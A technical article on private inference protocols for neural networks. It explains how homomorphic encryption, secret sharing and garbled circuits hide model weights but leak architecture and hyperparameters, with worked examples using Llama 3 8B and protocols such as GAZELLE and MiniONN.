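# Leakage of model architecture and hyperparameters in private inference protocols

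## Private inference and the parts of a model

Private inference uses cryptographic protocols to run one party's machine-learning model on another party's input without revealing the model or the input to the other party. Mann, Weinert and colleagues describe the typical setting in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*. A client holds an input x, and a server holds a neural network that computes a function f. The client should learn f(x) but nothing about f beyond what that result reveals, and the server should learn nothing about x. For example, the client might be a hospital with a patient's notes, and the server a company that spent a great deal of money on training its model.

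Nearly all private inference protocols hide the weights of the model f, which are the numbers it learned in training. Most still reveal its architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths, and the functions between them.

Protocols also differ in how much misbehaviour they tolerate. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps the whole transcript (everything it sends, receives and computes) and tries to learn more from it. A malicious party may send anything. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems that run transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They found that 55 assume semi-honest parties and 4 allow for malicious ones; the assumption was unclear for the other 3.

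### Homomorphic encryption, secret sharing and garbled circuits

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computing on ciphertexts. The client encrypts x under its own key, the server adds and multiplies the ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the result, which is the same as if the operations had been done on the plain numbers. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in the late 1970s. Schemes that allow a single operation, such as Paillier's, which allows addition, are fairly easy to build. A scheme that allows any computation is called fully homomorphic (FHE), and Craig Gentry found the first in 2009. Every ciphertext contains a small random term, called noise, which the encryption needs to be secure. Each operation makes the noise grow, until the ciphertext decrypts to a wrong number. Bootstrapping resets the noise by running the decryption algorithm under encryption, which is slow.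 A server that knows the computation in advance can avoid bootstrapping by choosing parameters large enough for the computation's multiplicative depth, which is the length of its longest chain of multiplications. Cryptographers call such a scheme levelled.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so additions and multiplications are all it needs. Suppose the client's input is (4, 5) and the server's layer has two neurons, one with weights (2, 1) and one with weights (−1, 3). The client sends Enc(4) and Enc(5). The server computes:

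2 · Enc(4) + 1 · Enc(5) = Enc(13)

−1 · Enc(4) + 3 · Enc(5) = Enc(11)

The server has handled only ciphertexts, and the four weights have not left its machine. But if it returned both results unchanged, the client could follow the protocol and still read the weights from the answers by sending (1, 0) and then (0, 1). So when a protocol returns the results of an inner layer, the server first adds a random number to each. If it adds 70 to the first result, the client decrypts 83 and the server stores −70.

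The two parties now hold 13 in secret-shared form. Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking parts that different parties hold; here the parts add up to the value. The arithmetic usually runs modulo a large power of two, so that 83 would be an equally likely share of any other number. Adding two shared values takes no communication, because each party adds the shares it has. Multiplying two shared values x and y does take some. The standard method uses a Beaver triple: random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, which the parties hold in shares before the input arrives. They reveal α = x − a and β = y − b to each other, which gives nothing away because a and b are random, and then compute shares of

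c + αb + βa + αβ = xy.

With x = 4, y = 3, a = 7 and b = 2, the parties reveal α = −3 and β = 1 and compute 14 − 6 + 7 − 3 = 12. Each multiplication that depends on an earlier one adds a round of messages.

Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, suit functions that are easier to write as Boolean gates than as sums and products. One party, the garbler, picks two random keys for every wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's truth table so that one key per input wire unlocks exactly one key for the output wire. The other party, the evaluator, works through the circuit gate by gate without knowing which bit a key stands for. The evaluator gets the keys for its own input bits from the garbler by oblivious transfer. In this protocol, the receiver picks one of two items and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn which was picked.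 A circuit can test whether a shared number is negative by adding the two shares and checking the sign bit. Each garbled circuit can be evaluated only once, because a second run on other inputs could give the evaluator both keys for a wire and break the secrecy.

### Why linear and non-linear layers get different tools

Networks put non-linear functions between linear layers because a stack of linear layers alone would collapse into a single matrix. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, and normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. None of these functions is a sum of products, so under CKKS, an approximate HE scheme common in work on language models, the server has to replace each of them with a polynomial. An accurate polynomial uses up multiplicative depth. Secret sharing and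 garbled circuits can handle comparisons bit by bit, but the parties have to exchange messages.

On ordinary hardware, matrix multiplications make up most of a transformer's work. Das and colleagues show that in private inference the non-linear steps dominate instead, and that the most demanding step depends on the tool. GELU requires the most communication between parties, but under HE it is a fairly shallow polynomial. The inverse square root in layer normalization requires the most multiplicative depth under HE.

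Many designers respond by switching tools in the middle of each layer. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs the matrix multiplications under CKKS, converts the results into shares, computes softmax, GELU and normalization on the shares, and converts back. The conversion uses the masking trick from the example above, so whatever the client decrypts carries a random pad. It also adds enough overhead that much of the paper deals with where to convert. Of the 62 systems in the audit, 19 are hybrids of this sort, 24 use only multi-party computation (the umbrella term for protocols such as secret sharing and garbled circuits), and 17 use only HE.

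### Weights, architecture and hyperparameters

Before training starts, a developer chooses the network's architecture, which is the number, types, order and sizes of its layers. Training then sets the weights. Hyperparameters are the settings that the developer chooses and training does not change, such as the number of bits per weight.

Multi-party computation treats a model's weights and architecture very differently. In its textbook form, which Mann and colleagues give, several parties evaluate a publicly known function on secret inputs. A neural network fits this form if the weights count as the server's secret input, which leaves the architecture as the public function. Zhu and colleagues state that both parties know the architecture, and security proofs in the field list such facts as permitted leakage. The term "model privacy" can obscure this. Das and colleagues first define it as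 hiding the server's weights and architecture, but in their audit of actual systems they use the term for the weights only, since the architecture and tensor dimensions usually stay visible.

Llama 3 8B, a language model whose weights Meta has published, is a convenient example because its configuration is public and several encrypted systems already run it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The hidden dimension is the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as it passes through the layers, each of which has two halves.

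The first half of the layer is attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer computes queries, keys and values from each token's vector. Each pair of a query and a key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights determine how much each value contributes to the token's output. Llama 3 8B does this in 32 parallel heads that each work on 128 numbers. It has only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set.

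The second half is the feed-forward block, which treats each token separately. Two matrices each expand the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, the feed-forward width. The block applies the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) to one result and multiplies the output entry by entry with the other result, and a third matrix shrinks the product back to 4,096. This arrangement is called SwiGLU. Across the model's 32 layers, a single token requires 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 evaluations of SiLU, each of which adds either depth or messages to a private protocol.

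At the two ends of the network stand tables with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The Llama paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000. *Strong Teacher Not Needed* (2026), a study of distillation whose largest model has the same dimensions, gives the exact figure of 128,256 and specifies separate tables for input and output. With that, the parameter count is a matter of multiplication:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
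|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices, one layer | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| Key and value matrices, one layer | 2 × 4,096 × (8 × 128) | 8,388,608 |
| Feed-forward matrices, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 |
| Normalization, one layer | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| All 32 layers | 32 × 218,112,000 | 6,979,584,000 |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
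| Final normalization | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 8,030,261,248 |

A few small integers and the knowledge that the feed-forward block is a SwiGLU with three matrices, rather than an older type with two, are enough to calculate the model's exact parameter count without using any of its weights. The same calculation with the published dimensions of the 70B model (80 layers, hidden dimension 8,192, feed-forward width 28,672) gives 70.55 billion. One can infer little about the architecture from the total alone, because many combinations of depth and width give about 8 billion parameters.

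The Llama paper's table of "key hyperparameters" lists both the number of layers and a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Private inference uses the number of layers but not the learning rate, which only controlled how far each training step moved the weights. Inference doesn't use the mix of training data either. For Llama 3, that mix was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. A developer may guard such details more closely than the layer count, but they never enter a protocol and so cannot leak from its transcript.

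The settings that matter at inference differ in how exposed they are. Some are numbers that go into an operation. Llama 3 encodes a token's position with rotations whose frequencies depend on a base of 500,000, and the server can in principle feed that constant into the computation like a weight. The layer count, the widths and the choice of activation function are harder to hide because they determine which operations are run and how many. Cryptography adds its own settings. Zhu and colleagues represent secret-shared real numbers as integers with a fixed number of fractional bits, and both parties have to use the same number of bits for their shares to add up to a meaningful value.

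### The size of the models in 2026

The models that private inference can handle are small by current standards. Das and colleagues report that the largest dense transformer under conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. The maximum was still 13 billion when they closed their collection in July 2026, by which time public models had passed a trillion. They exclude two larger systems from this series: a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks so that only about 2.8 billion parameters are active at a time, and a 70-billion-parameter model under partial encryption. Even the 13 billion somewhat overstates what the field can do, since it does not account for preparing key material in advance. Newer work has not raised the maximum, and the largest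 model in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is still Llama 3 8B. For a dense model of 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project about two minutes per token with the fastest online method, which would also need some 1.4 terabytes of prepared keys per query, and about 2.3 hours per token with a two-party hybrid. Without encryption, a token takes tens of milliseconds. These projections are extrapolations from smaller models, each under its own assumptions, and only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in the audit was directly comparable, so the ranking of methods is less reliable than the orders of magnitude.

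No frontier laboratory is known to serve a model this way. The closest to a public service is from a start-up, Belfort. De Poorter (2026) announced on 30 November, in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, that the company runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely under FHE at about two tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 processors. It is a research preview for test data only, and *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the online demonstration does not yet protect what users type. Google develops a compiler for homomorphic encryption, but its showcase consists of four small models, according to *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026). OpenAI said in November that it was testing "private inference", but it uses the term for a different method, which Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in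 Private Inference*. The prompt travels encrypted to a sealed-off machine, where code decrypts and reads it. Apple, Google and Meta already run clouds of this type, and their users have to trust the maker of the hardware, among others.

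## The architecture as information a security proof allows to leak

In the textbook form of secure computation, a network's architecture is the public function and its weights are part of the secret input. The function is public because the parties run it together. For example, the evaluator of a garbled circuit must know which wires lead into which gates. When two parties multiply secret-shared numbers, each uses up its part of a Beaver triple, so both know that they are multiplying and which shares are involved.

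*LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023) defines the client's output as y = A(x; W), where A is the public architecture, x the client's input and W the server's secret weights. The server could hide a structural fact by moving it from A into its secret input. The public function would then have to work for every possible value of that fact, which usually makes the function larger. In the extreme case, the whole circuit becomes an input to a universal circuit, which can simulate any circuit up to a given size.

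### The leakage function

A proof that the client learns nothing about W works by simulation. The prover describes an efficient algorithm, the simulator, which gets only what the client is allowed to know and has to produce a fake transcript. If no efficient test can tell the fake from a real transcript, then the real one is of no extra use to the client, who could have run the simulator alone. In the 2023 definition the simulator gets x and y. It can also use the architecture, which the definition doesn't list as an argument because it is public from the start. Written out in full, the requirement for a model M is:

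transcript(M, x) ≈ Sim(x, y, L(M))

Here L is the leakage function, and L(M) is everything the client may learn about the model besides the output. The sign ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart with more than negligible advantage.

The two-neuron layer from the previous section shows why some facts have to be in L(M). The client received its two results masked, so the simulator can fake the message by drawing two random numbers. It doesn't need the four weights, but it has to know how many numbers to draw. In a protocol that gives the client a share of every SiLU input in Llama 3 8B, the simulator has to draw 14,336 numbers for each token in each of 32 layers. The proof covers everything outside L(M), but it would still hold if the server sent L(M) to the client in plain text.

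*Foundations of Garbled Circuits* (Hoang, 2013) defines several such functions for circuits, called side-information functions. The smallest reveals only the numbers of inputs, outputs and gates. A larger one adds the wiring, another adds which gates compute XOR, and the largest reveals the entire circuit. Textbook garbling leaks the wiring but not what each gate does. The fast implementations Hoang discusses also reveal which gates compute XOR, because they use a trick that lets them process those gates with almost no work. A faster protocol can therefore leak more than the slower one it replaces, even when both have valid security proofs.

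### The anonymity set

Suppose two models M₀ and M₁ have the same leakage L and give the same answer y to the input x. The simulator then gets identical arguments in both cases, so

transcript(M₀, x) ≈ Sim(x, y, L) ≈ transcript(M₁, x).

If a client could tell the two real transcripts apart, it could also tell at least one of them from the simulation, which would contradict the proof. All models with the same leakage therefore form an anonymity set, and a client can tell them apart only by their outputs. The outputs can narrow this set considerably, since a client who sends many queries can rule out every model that would have answered any of them differently.

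Hoang also states this property as a game. An adversary chooses two pairs of a function and an input, with equal side information and equal outputs, receives one pair in garbled form and guesses which it is. Its advantage is 2 · Pr[correct] − 1, which is zero for random guessing. The game can accept insecure schemes that the simulation definition rejects. If the side information is the whole function, and that function is the hash SHA-256, the adversary would need two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody can find such inputs, so every scheme passes the test, including one that sends the input in the clear.

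The table uses models with public configurations to show how quickly the set shrinks. It compares Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 70B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each row adds one fact to L(M).

| Added to L(M) | Which of these models remain |
|---|---|
| "A transformer" | All four, along with every other transformer |
| 32 layers | Llama 3 70B drops out, with 80 layers |
| Hidden dimension 4,096 | The other three remain |
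| Feed-forward width 14,336 | Llama 2 7B drops out, with 11,008 |
| 8 sets of keys and values | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B remain |
| Vocabulary of 128,256 | Mistral 7B drops out, with 32,000 in its original version |

If L(M) includes the full configuration, the set of models consistent with the leakage still contains Llama 3 8B, all the copies that other developers have trained further, and every other way of assigning values to the 8,030,261,248 weights. At 16 bits per weight, that makes about 2 to the power of 128 billion models. The size of the set doesn't help a developer who wants to keep the architecture secret, because all of these models share it. In *Understanding Leakage in Searchable Encryption*, Boldyreva, Gui and Warinschi (2024) object to a similar measure for encrypted databases, the number of databases consistent with the leakage, because a high number can make a scheme look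 secure even when every candidate is close to the real database.

### What papers declare public

Private inference papers usually define L(M) in a paragraph on the threat model, but the level of detail varies widely. *Falcon* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a protocol for compact image-recognition networks, treats the number of layers and each layer's type, dimensions and bit width as public. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues, 2023) includes each layer's type and dimensions, parameters such as the size of the number field used for the arithmetic, and the mean and standard deviation of the training set. An engineer could reconstruct most of the network's architecture, but not its weights, from either list.

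Other papers state this assumption in a single sentence. *SecDTD* (2026) assumes that both parties know the architecture, as do Zhu and colleagues. Their theorem states only that the protocol securely realizes "the ideal inference functionality", and the threat model is where they specify that this functionality has a public architecture. *DegreeSpar* (2026) assumes that both the architecture and the "execution configuration" are public, so the way the parties run the network also counts as known.

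The leakage can extend to the weights. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two non-colluding servers compute on shares of a client's input. Both the architecture and the weights are public unless stated otherwise, and the protocol protects only the client by default. Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022), in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, propose revealing some weights on purpose. In their setting, a model owner hands an encrypted network to an outside cloud, and operations on unencrypted weights take much less computation. On a small image classifier, they revealed up to 80% of the weights, which made the encrypted multiplications four times faster. They found practically no security loss, which they measured by how much the revealed weights improved the accuracy of an attacker's copy.

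### Hard cases between architecture and weights

The formula y = A(x; W) separates a network's structure A from its weights W, but the designer can choose whether to include several facts about the network in A or in W.

Private inference protocols differ in whether they hide the filter size of a convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights called a filter across an image. A 3 × 3 filter is equivalent to a 5 × 5 filter whose outer ring of 16 weights is zero, so filter size can count as a structural choice or as a pattern in the weights. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) hides it and points out that an earlier protocol, MiniONN, does not. *BAYHENN* (2019) also hides it, although it declares protecting the network's structure out of scope. A client who learned the filter size could recognize some standard networks from the first layer alone, because ResNet-50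 begins with a 7 × 7 filter and VGG16 with a 3 × 3 one.

Public bit widths can leak information about a model, even though they only determine how coarsely the server rounds its numbers. Widths that differ between layers suggest which layers the developer found sensitive to rounding. Bit widths can also put limits on the weights. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier et al., 2025) makes all bit widths public and mentions a setting with 4-bit activations and a 14-bit accumulator, the register that adds up a neuron's inputs. A signed 14-bit register holds at most 8,191, and an unsigned 4-bit activation is at most 15. If the server guarantees that the register never overflows, the client can infer that the positive weights leading into any neuron add up to at most 546 rounding units.

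A public bit width also helped to break that system's protection of the weights. In the system, called SAFHIRE, the client decrypts the result of every linear layer and applies the non-linear function itself. The server shuffles the results first, and Biswas and colleagues argued that the shuffling and the noise in the ciphertexts together make it practically impossible to reconstruct the model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, observe that the noise has to stay below half a rounding step for decryption to work. A client who knows the step can therefore round the noise away. In the earlier two-neuron layer, with weights (2, 1) and (−1, 3) and a rounding step of 1, the client might receive −0.8 and 2.3 for the input (1, 0), which round to −1 and 2. For (0, 1) it gets 1 and 3 in some order after rounding. If the server reshuffles between queries, four possible weight matrices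 remain, or two if the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

SAFHIRE's actual leakage about a layer is these sorted lists. Kim and Lee define a game like Hoang's, in which an adversary chooses two models with different lists and must determine which one the server is running, and they show that the adversary always wins. For a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries suffice to recover the lists, and 5,712 queries recovered them without error for all 21 linear layers of a small image network. Kim and Lee also used the lists to identify models and to trace which model another one descends from.

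The positions of zero weights can be part of the architecture, which the proof allows to leak, or part of the secret weights. In a depthwise convolution, each filter reads only one channel of the image data, so if the layer is written as an ordinary convolution over four channels, three-quarters of each filter is zeros. In Falcon, Xu and colleagues reduce computation by letting neighbouring filters share these zeros. The client learns nothing new from this, because the positions follow from the layer type, which L(M) already contains. Pruning, which removes weights that seem to matter little after training, also leaves zeros, but their positions depend on the trained weights. A protocol that visibly skips these zeros therefore adds part of W to the leakage. A compression method that decides what to skip separately for each input can also put the client's privacy at risk. *DegreeSpar* warns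 that the number or positions of the remaining computations could then reveal information, and so distinguishes choices made before inference from choices made during it.

Normalization constants come in several kinds. The 8,192 scaling factors in each layer of Llama 3 8B are ordinary trained weights. The tiny number that keeps the layer from dividing by zero is a hyperparameter, and tells a client very little. Many image networks also store a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each channel, which they record during training and use to normalize the output of the preceding linear layer. The server can merge them into that layer:

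((w · x + b) − μ) / σ = (w / σ) · x + (b − μ) / σ

After this step, the constants are part of the secret weights and the protocol has one fewer operation. If the server published the constants, the client would learn the typical size and spread of the values inside the network. Further training usually shifts these, so the client could use them to tell two versions of the same model apart.

The training-set mean and standard deviation, which Diaa and colleagues treat as public, describe the data more than the network. Image classifiers commonly subtract the mean from each pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, and the client must know both numbers to do this before sharing its input. For a standard research dataset, the numbers are common knowledge and would mainly tell the client which dataset the developer used. For a hospital's private scans, they could reveal information about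 a patient. Suppose the hospital publishes a mean brightness of 0.5000 over 1,000 scans, adds one patient's scan, retrains and publishes 0.5003. If these figures are exact, the new scan has a mean brightness of 1,001 × 0.5003 − 1,000 × 0.5000 = 0.8003. The server could avoid this disclosure by merging the two numbers into the first linear layer, using the same algebra as above and a correction at the image borders where the layer pads with zeros.

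### How a correct proof can permit a costly leak

Searchable encryption, which lets a server search data it cannot read, faced this problem earlier. Boldyreva and colleagues describe SEAL, a scheme with a valid proof relative to its leakage function. Oya and Kerschbaum nevertheless worked out 23% of a user's queries after observing 500 of them on a collection of 30,109 emails, given approximate knowledge of the data and of which queries are common. Their attack used only leakage that the proof allowed. In the proof, the adversary's task is to tell a real transcript from a simulated one, which has almost nothing to do with exploiting the leakage. Boldyreva and colleagues propose separately defining what the attacker wants, calculating how much of it the leakage is expected to yield, and comparing that with the result for a scheme that leaks nothing.

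A protocol that leaks the full configuration of Llama 3 8B gives an attacker no new information about the architecture, since Meta has published it. The same protocol, with the same security proof, would reveal the full configuration of an unreleased model. Researchers have disagreed about which case is typical. *CHEETAH* (2019) argues that protecting the structure is usually unnecessary because many services build on well-known networks. *C2PI* (2023) objects that existing frameworks leak the whole architecture to the client, even though owners typically regard a carefully designed one as intellectual property, and *CSI Neural Network* (2018) warns that competitors could extract trade secrets from it. *CHEETAH*'s argument was stronger for the image classifiers of 2019 than it is for a language model whose developer keeps the configuration secret.

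The other reason designers leave the architecture public is the overhead of hiding it. Rizomiliotis and colleagues write that hiding it is possible in theory but "prohibitively expensive". *Cheetah* (2020), a different system from the 2019 one, acknowledges that its client learns the number and shape of the layers, and leaves padding the layers to future work.

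## What an interactive protocol shows the client

In an interactive protocol, client and server exchange new messages for every layer of the network, whereas non-interactive protocols need communication only at the beginning and the end. The survey by Mann and colleagues tabulates 14 systems, 11 of which are interactive. Interactive protocols meet three of the survey's four secrecy goals by hiding the client's input, the result and the weights, but they don't hide the architecture. In return, they can use the best tool for each type of layer. Using few rounds doesn't guarantee a hidden architecture. DeepSecure runs the whole network as a garbled circuit and counts as non-interactive, but both parties still have to know the circuit.

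### One layer, message by message

GAZELLE, the image-classification protocol by Juvekar and colleagues, is a useful example because several later systems build on it. It packs up to 2,048 numbers into one 32-kilobyte ciphertext. Each layer has four steps.

1. The client encrypts the layer's input and sends it to the server.
2. The server multiplies the input by its weights under encryption, adds a random mask to every result and sends the ciphertexts back. Their number gives the client a rough idea of the layer's width.
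3. The client decrypts its masked values and evaluates a garbled circuit that the server has prepared. The circuit removes the masks, applies the activation function and adds new masks. The client has to know which function the circuit computes and for how many values, so it learns the activation type and the exact width.
4. The client encrypts its share of the result and returns it. The server adds its own share under encryption, and the next layer begins. The number of repetitions gives the layer count.

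Suppose a layer has 3,000 outputs followed by ReLU. The client receives two ciphertexts, from which it can infer only that the width is between 2,049 and 4,096. But it also receives 16.3 megabytes of garbled circuits, at 5.43 megabytes per 1,000 ReLUs. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of the image, takes 15.6 megabytes per 1,000 outputs. Squaring, which some networks use instead of ReLU, needs no garbled circuit and only about three ciphertexts' worth of traffic for 2,048 values.

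These differences could also help an eavesdropper who sees only the size of the messages. In the online phase, 1,000 max-pooling outputs generate about as much traffic as 5,000 ReLUs. The eavesdropper could tell them apart by the traffic in the preparation phase, which is 3.2 times as much as in the online phase for ReLU and 1.9 times as much for max pooling.

The server can send the garbled circuits before the client has an input, since they depend only on the network's structure. A client could therefore learn the architecture from the preparation phase without ever making a query. Limiting queries, a common defence against copying a model through its answers, would not prevent this.

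The client learns much less about the linear step. It sees the encrypted input and the masked output, and any linear map of the right size could connect them. GAZELLE therefore hides whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected, as well as its filter size and stride (how far the filter moves at each step). The server could also hide a skip connection, which adds an earlier layer's output to a later one, by keeping the earlier ciphertext and adding it in. Consecutive linear layers merge into one, so the client can count only the non-linear steps.

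To maintain this protection, Juvekar and colleagues require function privacy, meaning that a returned ciphertext reveals only the result of the computation. Otherwise, the client could use its decryption key to measure the ciphertext's noise, which grows with the number of operations that produced it. In one variant of the convolution, the client also learns the filter size, because it has to surround the image with a margin of zeros whose width depends on that size. GAZELLE's packed variant avoids this by putting the zeros into the server's weights.

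Without padding and with a stride of 1, a filter of width f shrinks an image of width w to w − f + 1. Five 5 × 5 filters therefore turn a 28 × 28 image into five 24 × 24 images, or 2,880 values. The client sees only the total, but if it assumes the output images are square, their side length must be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24. A side of 24 would mean a filter of width 5 with a stride of 1.

A client may be able to learn more by timing the server's replies. In the GAZELLE benchmarks, a convolution from 128 channels to 128 channels on a 16 × 16 image took 107 milliseconds with a 1 × 1 filter and 704 milliseconds with a 3 × 3 filter, although the messages were the same size. The usual simulation proof covers the contents of the messages but not their timing, so the server would have to delay its faster replies to hide the difference.

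### How four protocols compare

MiniONN leaks the filter size because the client helps prepare the linear step. Liu, Juuti and colleagues, in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations*, write each convolution as a matrix multiplication. For each row w of the weight matrix, the client picks a random vector r of the same length, and the parties compute shares of the product w · r. A row contains one filter, which has 576 weights if it is 3 × 3 over 64 channels and 1,600 if it is 5 × 5. The client can't choose r without knowing this number. Liu and colleagues state that they don't protect the sizes of the matrices or the choice of activation function, and suggest that the server add dummy layers to hide them.

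*Cheetah*, the 2020 system, speeds up the server's part of GAZELLE but keeps the same messages, so it reveals the same layer count and sizes. One of its optimizations might also weaken GAZELLE's protection of the filter size, though the paper doesn't discuss this. *Cheetah* chooses encryption parameters separately for each layer according to how much noise the layer produces, and in a convolution the noise grows with the square of the filter width. The client needs some of these parameters to encrypt its values, so they may give it a rough hint about the filter size.

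*BAYHENN* uses no garbled circuits. The server sends the client the name of the activation function, and the client decrypts the results of the linear layers and applies the function itself. This hides the same facts as GAZELLE, but the decrypted values are not masked. To protect the weights, the server draws several versions of the network from a probability distribution and runs all of them. The paper argues by analogy that recovering weights from such noisy results is a hard problem. The analogy looks weak for the first layer, where the client knows the exact input. The client could average the noise away by repeating its query if the server drew new versions each time, or solve for each version if the server kept the same ones.

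| System | Layer count and sizes | Activation function | Filter size | Convolutional or fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniONN | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible from the matrix shapes |
| GAZELLE | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Cheetah | Visible | Visible | Hidden, apart from possible hints in the parameters | Hidden in the messages |
| BAYHENN | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |

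Juvekar and colleagues argue that GAZELLE hides the aspects of an architecture that are likely to be proprietary. This was reasonable for image classifiers, where filter sizes and strides are among the main design choices. A standard language model has neither, and most of its distinctive hyperparameters are widths and counts, which all four protocols leave visible.

### Reconstructing Llama 3 8B from one query

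Suppose a hybrid protocol ran Llama 3 8B and divided the work as Zhu and colleagues do. The server computes all matrix products, including those between queries and keys, and the client and server compute only the non-linear steps together. For simplicity, this example uses GAZELLE's 2,048 values per ciphertext, although a real protocol would need other parameters. The client sends a 100-token prompt and counts what it receives in each layer.

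| Joint step | Values | Ciphertexts | What the client can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First normalization | 409,600 | 200 | 409,600 / 100 = 4,096, the hidden dimension |
| Softmax | 320,000 | 157 | 320,000 / 100² = 32 heads |
| Second normalization | 409,600 | 200 | A second half of the layer follows |
| SiLU and product | 2 × 1,433,600 | 1,400 | 1,433,600 / 100 = 14,336, the feed-forward width |

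The last step takes two inputs per neuron, one for SiLU and one for the product, which identifies a SwiGLU block. The pattern repeats 32 times, so the model has 32 layers. A real protocol exchanges several messages within each step, but the client doesn't have to work out how to group them, because its software must know which step each message belongs to.

The client knows the vocabulary before the first message because it has to turn its text into tokens. *BOLT*, a hybrid protocol for transformers by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, explicitly treats tokenization as public. It also assumes that both parties know the dimensions of each layer and the scales of its parameters.

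Llama 3 8B has only 8 sets of keys and values for its 32 heads, but the number of sets does not appear in the table. The server computes the keys and combines them with the queries under encryption, so the client sees only the finished scores. Like the filter size in GAZELLE, the number of sets stays hidden because it concerns only the linear part. The client also can't see whether the input and output tables share their weights. If it assumes that each head works on 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers, as is common, and that the number of sets divides 32, it can narrow the parameter count to between 7.27 and 8.84 billion. The true count is 8.03 billion.

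Dividing the computation differently would close this gap. Iron, the protocol that Pang and colleagues improve on, multiplies queries and keys with multi-party computation. Both parties hold shares of the keys, so the client would count 1,024 numbers per token (8 × 128). The same would happen if the parties stored keys and values as shares while the model generated a longer answer.

The client learns less when the work is divided differently in some protocols. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a server that computes the mean and variance for each normalization under encryption. It sends only the variance to the client, which returns the inverse square root. One number per token would be enough for this, so the step need not reveal the hidden dimension. Designers usually choose where to switch between tools for speed, but this choice also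 affects which dimensions the client can count.

### Unpublished activation and attention designs

The client has to help compute any new activation function a developer invents, and how much it learns about the function depends on the protocol. In *BAYHENN* and the genomic system, the client evaluates the non-linear functions on its own machine, so it needs their complete formulas. In the genomic system, these functions are the inverse square root, softmax and GELU across 12 transformer blocks. This reveals no secrets, because the functions are standard and the weights are public. If a function were unpublished, a competitor could read its formula in the client's software.

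A garbled circuit can hide more, because the server can supply a function's constants as secret inputs. The client would then know the form of the function but not its exact shape. For some constants the server doesn't even need this. For example, a variant of SiLU has an adjustable steepness β:

z / (1 + e^−βz) = (1/β) · SiLU(βz)

The server can hide the activation function's steepness, β, by multiplying the weights before the function by β and dividing the weights after it by β. The client then helps compute an ordinary SiLU and can't tell that the developer chose a different steepness.

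When a protocol approximates an activation function with a polynomial, the coefficients can stay secret, but the number of multiplications reveals the degree. *BOLT* uses polynomials of degree 4 for GELU and degree 5 for tanh, with coefficients fixed in advance. Secret coefficients would add communication, because multiplying by them generally requires exchanging messages, while multiplying by public constants does not. A 100-token prompt to Llama 3 8B requires about 46 million evaluations of SiLU, so a degree-4 polynomial with secret coefficients could add as many as 184 million multiplications that require communication.

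The same distinction applies to changes in attention. The client would not see a new way to compute queries and keys, or to encode token positions, if the new step is linear and the server runs it alone. A replacement for softmax would be visible, because the parties compute that step together. The client would also see a change in which tokens attend to each other, if the protocol skips the scores it doesn't need. In a model where each token can use itself and all earlier tokens, a 100-token prompt has 5,050 scores per head. If each token could use only the latest 20 tokens, including itself, there would be 1,810, and the client could calculate the window length from the count.

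*BOLT* uses an unusual attention design that ranks tokens by their attention scores and drops the least important ones to save work in later layers. The parties sort the tokens with an oblivious algorithm, which makes the same comparisons whatever the data, so neither learns from the sorting which tokens remain. Both learn how many remain, because the later layers have fewer rows. A developer who wanted to keep such a technique secret could not run it this way.

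### When several servers do the work

Some protocols avoid showing the client the architecture by leaving the client out of the computation. In SecureML, as described in the survey by Mann and colleagues, the client splits its input into two shares, sends one to each of two servers and receives shares of the result. CrypTFlow uses three servers and also needs the client only to provide the input. Such a client has to know the sizes of the input and output, but nothing about the layers in between. Every participating server still learns the architecture. If the two servers belong to competing cloud providers, as the survey suggests they might, the developer has to reveal its design to at least one outside company, though it can bind that company by contract. The client has to trust the servers not to pool their shares, which would reveal its input.

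Helpers outside the main computation can also learn parts of the architecture. CrypTen, the framework Diaa and colleagues build on, relies on a third-party dealer to prepare Beaver triples. The dealer never sees an input or a weight, but it must know the number and shapes of the triples the parties need, which follow from the layers' dimensions.

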